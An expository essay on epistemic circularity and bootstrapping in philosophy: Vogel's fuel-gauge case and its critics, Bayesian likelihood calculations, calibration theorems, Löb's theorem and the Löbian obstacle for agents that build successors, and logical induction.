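Their standard example comes from Jonathan Vogel, who published it in 2000. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that is in fact reliable, but she has no evidence that it is and none that it isn't. She can't see into the tank and doesn't remember when she last filled it. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, spreads the story over ten days. On the first day, Roxanne reasons as follows:

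- The gauge reads "full". (She sees this.)
- The tank is full. (She believes the gauge.)
- So the gauge is right today. (This follows from the other two.)

The next day the gauge reads "¼", so she believes that the tank is a quarter full and that the gauge is right again. After ten days she believes the gauge has been right all ten times and concludes that it is reliable.

Vogel meant this as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight, the gauge and deduction are all reliable, and induction from a long record of success normally is too. Every step therefore seems to pass the reliabilist's test, which would make Roxanne justified in trusting a gauge she has never compared with anything.

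The induction isn't essential. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum supposes that Roxanne somehow knows that the gauge is either reliable or never right. She can then deduce from a single glance that it is reliable.

Roxanne's beliefs are also very coherent, in the sense that they support one another. She believes that the gauge gave ten readings, that the fuel level matched each one, and that the gauge is reliable, which explains the matches. Her beliefs would be just as coherent if the gauge were broken.

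### Circular arguments without circular premises

William Alston had already described this kind of reasoning on a much larger scale in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). He imagines someone who collects a large sample of beliefs based on the senses, such as the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and finds that 97 percent of them are true. Checking these beliefs requires using the senses, even though the result looks like good evidence that the senses are reliable. To find out whether the goldfinch was there, somebody has to look out the window or at a photograph.

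Anyone who had to defend the argument's premises for long enough would end up appealing to the reliability of the senses. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. It differs from ordinary circularity because "the senses are reliable" is not itself one of the premises. He thinks memory, introspection and reasoning are probably in the same position, so that every otherwise good argument for their reliability depends on using them.

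Alston nevertheless concludes that such an argument can justify its conclusion. If people can be justified in believing what they see without first being justified in believing that their senses are reliable, they can be justified in accepting the premises, and the conclusion follows. The argument can't convince anyone who doubts their senses, because that person will doubt the premises too. Alston later admitted that this is "a stone instead of bread", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports. If gazing into a crystal ball is reliable, its record shows that it is, but this doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust crystal balls.

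Stewart Cohen showed in 2002 that the difficulty affects any theory, not just reliabilism, on which people can gain knowledge from a source before they know that the source is reliable. Such theories make it too easy to know that a source is reliable, which Cohen called the problem of easy knowledge.

Van Cleve points out that coherentists do not avoid this problem by requiring the system to include a belief that the source is reliable. Under that requirement, Roxanne knows nothing about her fuel until she knows that the gauge is reliable, but she can still go through the same steps, and all her beliefs become justified together at the end. BonJour's Observation Requirement has a similar weakness, because a believer could come to trust their own spontaneous beliefs by Roxanne's method.

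### Which step to reject

Barnett sets out the reasoning that leads to the unwelcome conclusion as four premises:

1. Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full on the first day.
2. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge was right that day.
3. If so, she is justified in believing that it made no errors in ten days.
4. If so, she is justified in believing that it is reliable.

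Barnett rejects premise 1. On his view, nobody is justified in trusting a source without prior justification for believing that it is reliable. Using a source to assess its own reliability is then not especially wrong, and Roxanne's mistake was to trust the gauge's fuel readings without that prior justification.

Requiring evidence of reliability before trusting a source is very plausible for fuel gauges but hard to apply to every source. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, points out that people seem to need a justified belief that perception is reliable before they can trust it, but also seem to have to trust it before they can justify that belief. If both are true, nobody can ever be justified in trusting perception. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, objects that such requirements over-intellectualise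 knowledge. Crispin Wright's solution is that people are entitled to trust basic sources such as perception without any evidence, though they still need evidence about gauges. This avoids the circularity, but it lets people assume that perception is trustworthy without having found out that it is.

Premise 2 is difficult to reject. Anyone who rejects it must say that Roxanne is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, but has no justification for believing that the gauge is right, even though she can see that the third belief must be true if the other two are.

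Premise 3 looks weaker, because small risks add up. If a gauge is right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 60 percent chance of being right ten times in a row. But Roxanne could avoid this objection by concluding that the gauge was right *nearly* every day, which would still be good evidence of its reliability.

Jonathan Weisberg's response, published in 2010, blocks the final inference in premise 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* explains his idea in terms of probability. Suppose someone infers intermediate conclusions from some premises, then infers a final conclusion from the intermediate ones. There is "feedback" if the final conclusion is more probable given the intermediate conclusions than it was given the premises. Roxanne's premises are the ten readings, which are no evidence of whether the gauge is reliable.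 Her intermediate conclusions are that the readings matched the tank, which would be excellent evidence of reliability if she had learned it some other way. Under Weisberg's No Feedback principle, she cannot use these intermediate conclusions to infer that the gauge is reliable.

Stated this simply, the principle would also forbid a lot of ordinary reasoning. A forecast of rain makes rain likely, and rain makes it likely that a cricket match will be called off. The match is more likely to be called off given rain than given only the forecast, but we can still reason from the forecast to rain, and from rain to cancellation, as long as the forecast alone makes cancellation likely enough. So the principle should forbid a conclusion only when the original premises don't support it well enough by themselves. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, also think a blanket ban goes too far, and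 argue that more modest restrictions will block Roxanne's reasoning.

Weisberg's principle gives reliabilists an answer to one of Vogel's questions, how a chain of reliable steps could be unreliable as a whole. Bootstrapping gives the same favourable verdict on good and broken gauges, so reliabilists can say that it isn't a reliable process. Vogel objected that any piece of reasoning belongs to many types of process, some reliable and some not, so a reliabilist could get whichever verdict they wanted by choosing the type. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, replies that reliabilists have this difficulty with every belief. Someone who recognises a maple tree through a window is using a reliable process if we call it recognising trees by sight, and perhaps an unreliable one if we call it identifying trees behind solid obstructions. That reply is fair, but it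 leaves the general difficulty unsolved.

Briesen also admits that banning bootstrapping has a drawback. A reliabilist who accepts the ban can still say that people's beliefs about the world are justified, because their senses are in fact reliable. But if a sceptic asks what justifies the reliabilist in believing this, the reliabilist seems to need the banned reasoning to answer.

Some philosophers accept the conclusion in a limited form. Michael Bergmann holds that bootstrapping is harmless if the person doesn't doubt the source and has no reason to. Peter Markie holds that it seems defective only because it is useless in an argument with somebody else. Cohen replied that it doesn't persuade the person doing it either. Melchior (2020), in *The persuasiveness puzzle about bootstrapping*, thinks that it sometimes does. Children have beliefs about the world in their first year, but they can't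 form full beliefs about their senses, or about whether their senses are reliable, until about the age of four. They then come to trust their senses partly because of things they learned by using them. But an adult who is wondering whether a fuel gauge is reliable will usually suspend judgment about the fuel until they can use a dipstick. Melchior's explanation of why people accept bootstrapping in one case and not the other is convincing, but it is mainly about psychology, since a child with defective senses might come to trust them in much the same way.

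### A test that nobody can fail

Titelbaum diagnoses the problem without relying on any particular theory of justification. Roxanne knows in advance that, whatever the gauge reads, she will conclude that it was right. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if the investigator starts without justification for a claim and knows two things: that the investigation won't justify believing that the claim is false, and that it will justify believing the claim if the claim is true. He argues that a correct theory of justification won't allow such investigations, apart from some special cases such as those involving memory loss.

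In Titelbaum's example, a king has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it isn't. The jester obeys, and all his stories happen to be true. Titelbaum says it would be absurd for the king to be justified in believing the rumour at the end of the evening, since he would have heard equally convincing stories either way.

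Vogel had considered this kind of diagnosis and rejected it, pointing out that people know they are conscious even though no one can find out that they are unconscious. Titelbaum answers that checking whether one is conscious isn't a no-lose investigation, because a person never knows what the check will show before being justified in believing that they are conscious. Roxanne, by contrast, started without any justification for trusting the gauge.

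This explains well why bootstrapping seems like cheating. But most bad tests can be failed occasionally, and the definition doesn't tell us how much evidence we get from passing one.

### Ten matches

Suppose Roxanne's gauge has only two readings, "more than half full" and "less than half full". A reliable gauge is right 95 percent of the time and a bad one 50 percent, with independent errors. Roxanne starts with a probability of 0.5 that hers is reliable. Her brother drives the car or adds fuel every night, as in one of Titelbaum's versions, so both levels are equally likely each morning and the readings have no pattern for her to learn from.

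Before she looks at the gauge on the first morning, the probability that it will be right is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725, and it is still 0.725 after she sees the reading. The probability that all ten readings are right is 0.30 both before she sees any of them and after she has seen them all, so she has learned something about her fuel but has gained no evidence about whether the gauge is reliable.

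Bayes' theorem is easiest to use here in terms of odds. If E is the evidence, then

new odds = old odds × P(E | reliable) / P(E | bad)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Let E be the fact that the reading matches what Roxanne believes about the tank. She takes her belief from the gauge, so a match is certain with either kind of gauge. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/1, and the odds are still even after ten matches.

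If Roxanne mistook these matches for ten observations that the gauge was right, she would use a ratio of 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 each time, and the odds would rise to 1.9¹⁰, or about 613 to 1. Weisberg's principle forbids this feedback, because she would be treating something she inferred from the data as more data.

Now suppose she checks the gauge against a dipstick that is right 90 percent of the time and whose errors are independent of the gauge's. The two match if both are right or both are wrong. With a reliable gauge, the probability of a match is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. With a bad gauge, it is 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.50. Each match therefore multiplies the odds that the gauge is reliable by 1.72, and ten matches raise them to about 227 to 1. The table compares the dipstick with other checks she could use.

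| What Roxanne compares the gauge with | Chance of a match if reliable | Chance of a match if bad | Likelihood ratio | Odds after ten matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A belief taken from the gauge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| A coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| A dipstick that is right 60 percent of the time | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1.18 | 5 to 1 |
| A 90 percent dipstick, but half the time she copies the gauge instead | 0.93 | 0.75 | 1.24 | 9 to 1 |
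| A 90 percent dipstick | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.72 | 227 to 1 |
| A perfect dipstick | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.90 | 613 to 1 |

Copying the gauge's reading half the time produces more matches than using the dipstick every day, but each match is much weaker evidence that the gauge is reliable. Anyone who judged the gauge by the number of matches would prefer the worse test.

Dipstick readings can also be evidence against the gauge. A mismatch has a likelihood ratio of 0.14/0.50, or 0.28. After nine matches and one mismatch, the odds are about 37 to 1 that the gauge is reliable. After five matches and five mismatches, the average result for a bad gauge, the odds are about 39 to 1 that it is bad.

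Roxanne doesn't need to know beforehand that the dipstick is reliable. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the dipstick is right 90 percent of the time and that it is right only 50 percent of the time. Ten matches would then raise the odds that the gauge is reliable to about 114 to 1, and would also make it very likely that the dipstick is reliable. As with agreement among independent witnesses, she needs only to start with some chance that each is reliable and some reason to think that they don't share their errors. If both go wrong whenever the car is parked on a hill, and she always parks on a hill, they could match every day and still be wrong.

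These calculations are about what Roxanne should think given her own uncertainty, while reliabilists hold that justification depends on how reliable her gauge really is. A reliabilist can therefore accept the calculations and still hold that her beliefs about the fuel are justified. They only have to give up the idea that comparing ten such beliefs with the readings that produced them provides a record of success.

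### Glymour's bootstrapping

Philosophers of science had already used the word "bootstrapping" for a more respectable method. Many theories include quantities that nobody can measure directly. Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that scientists may use a theory to calculate such quantities from their data, and then use the results to test the same theory. This resembles Roxanne's method, but Glymour required that the data could have contradicted the hypothesis under test.

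Ohm's law says that voltage equals current times resistance. A student can measure voltage and current but not resistance, and assumes that a component's resistance stays the same. At 6 volts, the current is 2 amps, so by Ohm's law the resistance is 3 ohms. The student could now "test" the law on the same measurement and find that 6 equals 2 × 3. But the test would have succeeded with any current. If the current had been 5 amps, the calculated resistance would have been 1.2 ohms, and 5 × 1.2 is also 6.

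The student then raises the voltage to 12. Given a resistance of 3 ohms, the law predicts a current of 4 amps. If the meter showed 5, the calculated resistance would be 2.4 ohms, and either the law or the assumption of constant resistance would have to be false. So if the meter shows 4, the law has passed a real test, even though the student used the law to calculate the resistance. Suppose a result this close has a probability of 0.95 if the law and the assumption hold, and 0.10 if they don't. The likelihood ratio is then 9.5, compared with 1 for the "test" that used one measurement twice.

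Roxanne could test her gauge in the same way, without a dipstick. Suppose it shows litres, nobody else uses the car, and she doesn't refuel. On Monday she drives 100 kilometres and the reading falls by 8 litres, so she works out that the car uses 8 litres per 100 kilometres. On Tuesday she drives 250 kilometres on similar roads. If the gauge is accurate, the reading should fall by about 20 litres. A stuck or erratic gauge would be unlikely to show that.

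All the fuel readings in this test come from the gauge, but Roxanne also relies on the distances and on the fact that cars use more fuel on longer journeys. The test also can't detect some faults. A gauge that doubled every change would have fallen by 16 litres on Monday and 40 on Tuesday. It would have passed the test, but Roxanne would have been wrong about how much fuel the car uses.

*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that it is dogmatic to believe a witness is reliable just because he says so, but that it can be harmless to judge his reliability by critically examining a rich body of his testimony. One reason is that a careless witness who says a great deal will probably contradict himself somewhere, though a careful liar may not.

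### When a source's outputs are evidence

These cases differ in whether the learner would have been less likely to observe the same thing if the source had been unreliable. Let R be the hypothesis that the source is reliable, B some particular way in which it could be unreliable, and E everything that the learner has observed, including how the test worked. Then E supports R over B exactly when

P(E | R) > P(E | B)

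The evidence E supports R, the hypothesis that the source is reliable, over all the alternatives together only if E is more probable when R is true than when R is false. The probability of E when R is false is an average over the ways the source could be unreliable, weighted by how likely each one is. E must not include anything the learner inferred only by trusting the source.

It follows that a test result can support R over B only if another possible result would have supported B over R. The probabilities of all the possible results add up to 1 on each hypothesis, so if one result is more probable on R than on B, at least one other must be less probable on R. This is Titelbaum's point in terms of probability. The condition applies whether or not the source took part in its own test.

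The king's evening with the jester fails the condition, because he would have heard equally convincing stories whether or not the rumour was true. Consistency among a model's own answers also fails it if training rewards consistency and the model can give consistent wrong answers as easily as consistent right ones. Roxanne's test with the odometer meets the condition when B is an erratic gauge, but fails it when B is one that doubles every change.

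Barnett has another, less obvious example. Raymond is on an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks a man whether he is a knight, and the man says yes. Barnett counts this as a clear case of illegitimate circularity, and Raymond certainly shouldn't just believe the man. But if the three types are equally common, the man's answer raises the probability that he is a knight from 0.33 to 0.40, because a knight or a knave would have said yes, but a fool might have said no.

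Agreement between the senses is evidence against some kinds of error but not others. If sight and touch made frequent and unrelated errors, a cup would rarely feel the way it looks. Cups nearly always feel the way they look, which is strong evidence against such errors, even though people can check this only with their senses. But if a machine were feeding someone a perfectly consistent illusion, the cup would look and feel exactly the same. The likelihood ratio between this illusion and reliable senses is therefore 1, so the agreement doesn't change that person's prior odds.

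## A learner's confidence in its own reasoning

Reasoning is even harder to check than the senses, because any check on it requires more reasoning. A learner can at least ask whether its methods look reliable by their own standards. For many kinds of learner, this question can be answered mathematically, and the answer is usually yes.

### Certain of being calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days when she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Philip Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run.

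The theorem covers the forecasts of 30 percent and any other test set of days chosen by a rule that uses only what the forecaster knew before each outcome, such as "all days that follow a wet day". Let r be the proportion of test days so far on which it rained, and f the average forecast for those days. If the test set grows forever, the forecaster must give probability 1 to r − f approaching 0.

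A coherent forecaster never expects to be wrong in a particular direction. Each day's error is 1 minus her forecast if it rains, and 0 minus her forecast if it doesn't. By her own probabilities, the expected error is always 0, whatever has happened before, so she expects the errors to cancel out. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of n errors has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.005 for 10,000 test days.

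All these probabilities are the forecaster's own, and the actual weather may not match them. Lena, for example, began by considering every proportion of white balls in the urn equally likely. After w white balls in n draws, her probability that the next ball is white is (w + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the balls alternate forever, starting with white.

| Balls drawn so far | Lena's probability that the next is white | Next ball |
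|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | white |
| 1 | 0.667 | black |
| 2 | 0.5 | white |
| 3 | 0.6 | black |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | white |
| 1,001 | 0.5005 | black |

Over all the draws Lena seems well calibrated, since her forecasts are close to one half and half of the balls are white. Dawid suggests testing forecasters like her more strictly, by looking only at draws that follow a white ball. On those draws she always gives white a probability a little above one half, and the ball is always black. She will make this mistake forever, because she thinks the order of the colours is irrelevant. Her failure doesn't contradict the theorem, since she gave the alternating sequence a probability of 0, as she did every other infinite sequence in which both colours keep appearing.

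Dawid found his result disturbing. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum has an even chance of exceeding, and that the maximum is higher than her figure on 80 of the first 100 days. She gave a result this extreme a probability of less than one in a billion. Most people would conclude that she guesses too low and would raise her next forecast. But if she is coherent, her next forecast already takes the record into account, and she has to stand by it. Dawid thought that sensible forecasters would recalibrate anyway, and that this made coherence doubtful as a universal standard.

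He also doubted that any prior could guarantee calibration, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can. If it rained whenever a forecaster put the chance of rain below 0.5, and never otherwise, her forecasts would be miscalibrated whatever her prior.

Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's article, was less worried. He pointed out that coherence is a very mild requirement, since even someone who is sure it will rain on all odd-numbered days and no even-numbered ones can meet it. He also thought that nobody could write down a prior that anticipates every future observation and discovery. If so, a person who recalibrates may just be correcting a rough statement of what they believed.

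The theorem also depends on feedback. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) report that without feedback, forecasters who regard the order of a set of events as irrelevant expect to be calibrated only if they also think the events are independent. If Lena never saw the balls, she would give each one a probability of 0.5 of being white while thinking that the true proportion could be anything, so she would not expect to be calibrated.

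### Is the certainty a fault?

Belot (2013) made a similar complaint about the theorems according to which Bayesians are certain to learn the truth. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, whose title uses an old word for pride, he argues that these theorems require a kind of arrogance of Bayesians.

One of his examples is a learner who sees the binary digits of a number one at a time and wants to know whether the number is rational, meaning that its digits eventually repeat. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.5 to the digits having come from coin flips and divides the other 0.5 among all the repeating sequences, with 0.05 going to the one that is all zeros. If the first ten digits are zeros, she will be more than 99 percent confident that the number is rational, since coin flips have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing ten zeros. If the digits then become irregular for long enough, her confidence will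 fall below 1 percent. Another long run of zeros will raise it above 99 percent again, because she gave some probability to every number that ends in zeros. Someone who knew her prior could keep choosing digits this way forever, producing an irrational number that she would repeatedly become almost sure was rational.

The learner gives the set of such sequences probability 0. Belot replies that such sequences are typical in a topological sense that doesn't depend on anyone's probabilities. We can picture this as a game in which two players take turns adding as many digits as they like to a sequence. A property is typical if the second player can always ensure that the infinite sequence has it. Here the second player can do this by adding, on every turn, enough zeros to make the learner confident and then enough irregular digits to make her doubtful.

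But by the same standard, a typical series of coin tosses has no stable proportion of heads, because the second player can add heads until the proportion passes 90 percent and then tails until it drops below 10 percent. Nobody expects a real coin to do this, so typicality in this sense can be a poor guide to what will happen. Whether convergence to the truth is typical also depends on the problem. *Pride and Probability* shows that it is topologically typical for several natural classes of problems, but that every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it isn't.

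*Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* tries to answer the worry by considering large but finite numbers of observations, over which Bayesians needn't be certain of success. For example, the forecaster who names a temperature each day has to give a probability of about 4 percent to the actual temperature exceeding hers on fewer than 49 percent or more than 51 percent of the first 10,000 days. This makes her sound more reasonable, although the 4 percent still comes from her own prior.

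Adam Elga replied in 2016 that Bayesians can be humble if they give up countable additivity, which extends the addition axiom to infinite lists of statements of which only one can be true. Suppose a learner gives a probability of 0.5 to all the balls in an infinite series being white and 0.5 to exactly one being black. She has no idea where the black ball would be, so she gives each position a probability of 0. This breaks countable additivity, because infinitely many zeros don't add up to 0.5. Seeing a million white balls doesn't change her probabilities, since she was already sure that the black one wouldn't be among the first million. If all the balls are white, she will stay at 0.5 forever. She knows this, so she gives a probability of 0.5 to never finding out.

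Gong et al. show that credences proposed in this spirit can be deceptive, meaning that they converge to certainty about something false. Giving up countable additivity allows this. For example, someone picks a whole number, either by counting how many tosses a coin takes to land heads or by a method that gives every number a probability of 0, and the learner thinks the two methods equally likely. Whatever the number is, she will become certain that it came from the coin, because only the coin gave that number a positive probability. Before she learns the number, she therefore has to give a probability of 0.5 to becoming certain of a falsehood.

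Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that critics have misread Belot. They build a stronger version of his argument by analogy with de Finetti's objection to making countable additivity compulsory. On this reading, a theory of rationality may permit people to be certain that they will find the truth, but shouldn't require it. That seems the most defensible form of Belot's charge. Still, a humble learner's doubts come from her prior as much as a proud learner's confidence does, so neither is independent evidence of how well the learner will do.

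### Methods that recommend themselves

In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, David Lewis considers a person who wants to choose the most accurate method of learning from evidence. They can't know which method is most accurate, so they have to estimate each one's accuracy, and they need a method to do that. Lewis compares this to consulting consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, where a reader would already have to know which magazine to trust before relying on its rankings.

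Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. Immodesty is a reasonable requirement. If a method rates a rival as more accurate, someone who trusts the method should switch to the rival, so their trust can't be stable. But Lewis also says immodesty is "too easy to come by". He borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable, and saw the answer "Yes".

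More respectable methods pass just as easily. After seeing ten white balls, Lena, Faye and Uma gave probabilities of 11/12, 1/2 and 1/3 that the next ball would be white. The table shows the squared-error penalty each of them expects for each answer.

| Who is estimating | Penalty for 11/12 | Penalty for 1/2 | Penalty for 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Faye | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
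| Uma | 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Any coherent learner expects her own answer to do best on any strictly proper measure of accuracy.

The test can be much harder to pass with other measures of accuracy. Lewis applied it to a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had studied. These methods add λ imaginary observations to the real ones, divided equally among the possible kinds, and use the resulting frequency as the probability. Lena's method has λ = 2 when there are two colours. Carnap measured accuracy by the average squared error in estimating frequencies from samples of a given size. Lewis proved that on this measure, for any given evidence, exactly one value of λ gives an immodest method.

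This looked like a way to choose a method without further assumptions. Spielman's *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models* called it an important solution to the main unsolved problem of Carnap's programme, if it was correct. But if every ball drawn so far has been white, even if there has been only one draw, the winning value is λ = 0, and someone who uses it will be certain that the next ball is white. Lewis thought this clearly unreasonable and preferred to reject Carnap's measure of accuracy. He was therefore relying on a prior judgment about which method was reasonable, and requiring the self-recommendation to fit it.

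### Proofs about proofs

A learner might hope to prove that its reasoning is reliable. Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, such as the standard axioms for the whole numbers (Peano arithmetic). Since numbers can encode sentences and proofs, some of T's sentences are about what T can prove. Ideally, T would prove, for every sentence S, that if T proves S, then S is true.

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a formal system T includes basic arithmetic, it can prove "if T proves S, then S" for a sentence S only if it can prove S itself. If T proved "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would therefore prove that 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, there is at least one sentence for which it can't prove that its own proofs are sound.

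The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence C, which is "if T proves C, then S". The proof assumes that T proves "if T proves S, then S".

1. Suppose that T proves C. Then T proves "if T proves C, then S", because that is what C is.
2. T also proves "T proves C", because checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic.
3. From these two, T proves S. By the assumption, S is therefore true.
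4. All this reasoning is available within T, so T proves "if T proves C, then S". But that is C, so T proves C.
5. By arithmetic again, T proves "T proves C". Together with C, this gives a proof of S.

A stronger system can prove that T is sound, but then the same question arises about the stronger system. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including all those that state its own soundness. In formal logic, a system's ability to prove all such sentences about itself is therefore a sign that it is inconsistent.

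This creates a difficulty for an agent that builds a successor. Suppose a program presses a button only after proving in T that pressing it is safe, and must decide whether to hand over to a faster program with the same rule. It can't examine every button the successor will press, since saving that work was the reason for building the successor. The successor will press a button only if T proves that doing so is safe. To conclude that the successor will be safe, the original program has to infer "this is safe" from "T proves that this is safe" for buttons it hasn't examined. By Löb's theorem, T allows this inference only when T already proves that pressing the button is safe.

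The agent could instead approve a successor that uses a weaker system, one that T can prove sound. But that successor's own replacement would need a still weaker system. If the agent starts with the strongest of six systems, each of which can prove only the weaker ones sound, the fifth replacement can't approve another. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. The result is odd because the agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

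### Prices for mathematical claims

An agent may not need to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound if it can be justifiably confident that it is. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because its axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a coherent learner has to be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has calculated the digit.

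*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with a weaker one and treats a learner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.7 means anyone can buy or sell a share for 70 cents. Meanwhile, a slow "deductive process" publishes more and more theorems.

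Each day, a trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of truth and falsehood consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents a share and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and has gained $500 after 1,000 days.

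A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose a strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm combines more and more trading strategies into one, and each day finds prices at which the combined strategy can gain almost nothing.

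These prices exist because traders have to respond to price changes continuously, without sudden jumps. For example, a sentence might be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would be stable. With continuous strategies, the market's prices for a series of such sentences approach 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of it they will fall on.

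Many good properties follow. The prices become probabilistically coherent in the limit. If a program can quickly write down a series of theorems that are hard to prove, the market learns to give them prices near $1, often long before the proofs appear. The self-trust result is roughly that

P_now(S | P_later(S) > p) ≳ p

where ≳ means "at least, or very nearly". If the market learned that it would later give S a probability above 0.95, it would now give S a probability of at least about 0.95, even if its current price were low. The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly, to allow for sentences about the market's own future prices. If a sentence is true only if its later price is below 0.5, learning that this price will be 0.5 or more should make the market reject the sentence now.

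This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the market never proves that it is sound. A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic becomes almost certain that no proof of a contradiction from the axioms fits within a million symbols, or within any other length it can compute. But its probability that the axioms are consistent stays below 1, even in the limit.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) calls logical induction a partial solution. The guarantees concern the long run, with no useful limit on how long they take to hold. If someone set every price on day 23 to zero, the market would still count as a logical inductor. The algorithm also doesn't choose actions, so its trust in its own future beliefs doesn't by itself determine whether an agent should hand over to a successor.

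### What settles the bets

Logical inductors exist for every deductive process, including those that output false statements. For example, a deductive process could use Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the added axiom is false, but the new theory is still consistent, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's. A logical inductor for the new theory becomes certain that Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction, but also nearly certain that reaching it takes more than a million symbols, or any other number it can compute. Its prices become coherent and it trusts its future beliefs, just like a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic alone. No trader can profit by betting against the false axiom, because the deductive process settles the bets and counts the axiom as true.

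If the process published no theorems, no efficient trader could exploit a market whose prices for a sentence and its negation added up to a dollar, however far those prices were from the truth. The price of the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" would have to stay strictly between 0 and 1 in the limit, whatever the digit was. So the rule against exploitation makes the market coherent, but only the theorems make its prices accurate about mathematics.

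Even the market's beliefs about itself depend on what the deductive process publishes. The market's past and present prices are the results of a computation, so claims about them are arithmetical. Traders can profit from errors in the market's beliefs about its own prices only if the deductive process eventually publishes what the prices were. The self-trust theorem therefore assumes a source that reports correctly on the market.

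The stream can also report data from outside mathematics, such as bits from a webcam, which Garrabrant and colleagues mention, or the colours of balls. Suppose Lena traded shares at her own prices while the balls alternated. A trader who bought a share in "white" after each black ball and sold one after each white ball would gain about 50 cents a draw forever. A logical inductor that received the same reports would learn the pattern, because a strategy this simple can't exploit it. Lena was just as certain of her calibration, but her prior didn't allow for the pattern.

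### Examining a mind with itself

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers what to do when the chain of reasons reaches the principles of reasoning themselves. For example, people expect the future to resemble the past because this expectation has worked before, which is circular. Yudkowsky answers that people should examine such principles like anything else, by asking how well the principles work and whether the universe seems to be the kind in which they would work. People have to use their present minds for this, since even a decision to trust a computer instead would be their own.

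Yudkowsky distinguishes this from declaring some assumption beyond question, and from believing a sheet of paper that reads "Everything on this sheet is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams". The sheet fully supports itself, but there is no plausible explanation for how the correct mass could have got onto it. If believing such sheets worked, a person could learn about the universe without observing it.

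The hardest test for this view is a reasoner with the opposite principles. Otto thinks that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. After n draws, b of them black, he gives the next ball a probability of (b + 1)/(n + 2) of being *white*. After ten white balls, he gives white a probability of 1/12, while Lena gives it 11/12. Otto is coherent, because any rule that gives a probability for each next ball defines a prior over whole sequences. By Dawid's theorem, he is certain that he will be calibrated. He is also immodest, since he expects a penalty of 0.15 for his own answer and 1.54 for Lena's, while she expects 0.15 for hers and 1.54 for his.

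Otto has favoured black on each of the last nine draws and been wrong every time. If we point this out, he can apply his rule to his own record. Nine failures and no successes give his next prediction a 10/11 chance of being right, close to the 11/12 he already gave to black. Yudkowsky imagines such beings explaining why they keep using priors that never work: "Because it's never worked for us before!" A good record would trouble Otto more, because if the balls alternated and his predictions kept coming true, his rule would lead him to expect the next one to fail.

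Yudkowsky concedes that most randomly generated minds would be wrong even after they became internally consistent. But human minds aren't random, because natural selection would have eliminated anyone who reasoned like Otto. This argument can't persuade Otto, who might accept every fact about evolution and conclude that minds like his are due for some success. If it is true, though, it describes a real difference between him and us, because it explains how human habits of thought could have come to suit the world. Yudkowsky also points out in *My Kind of Reflection* that five accurate maps of a city will agree with one another, but so will an imaginary map and four copies of it.

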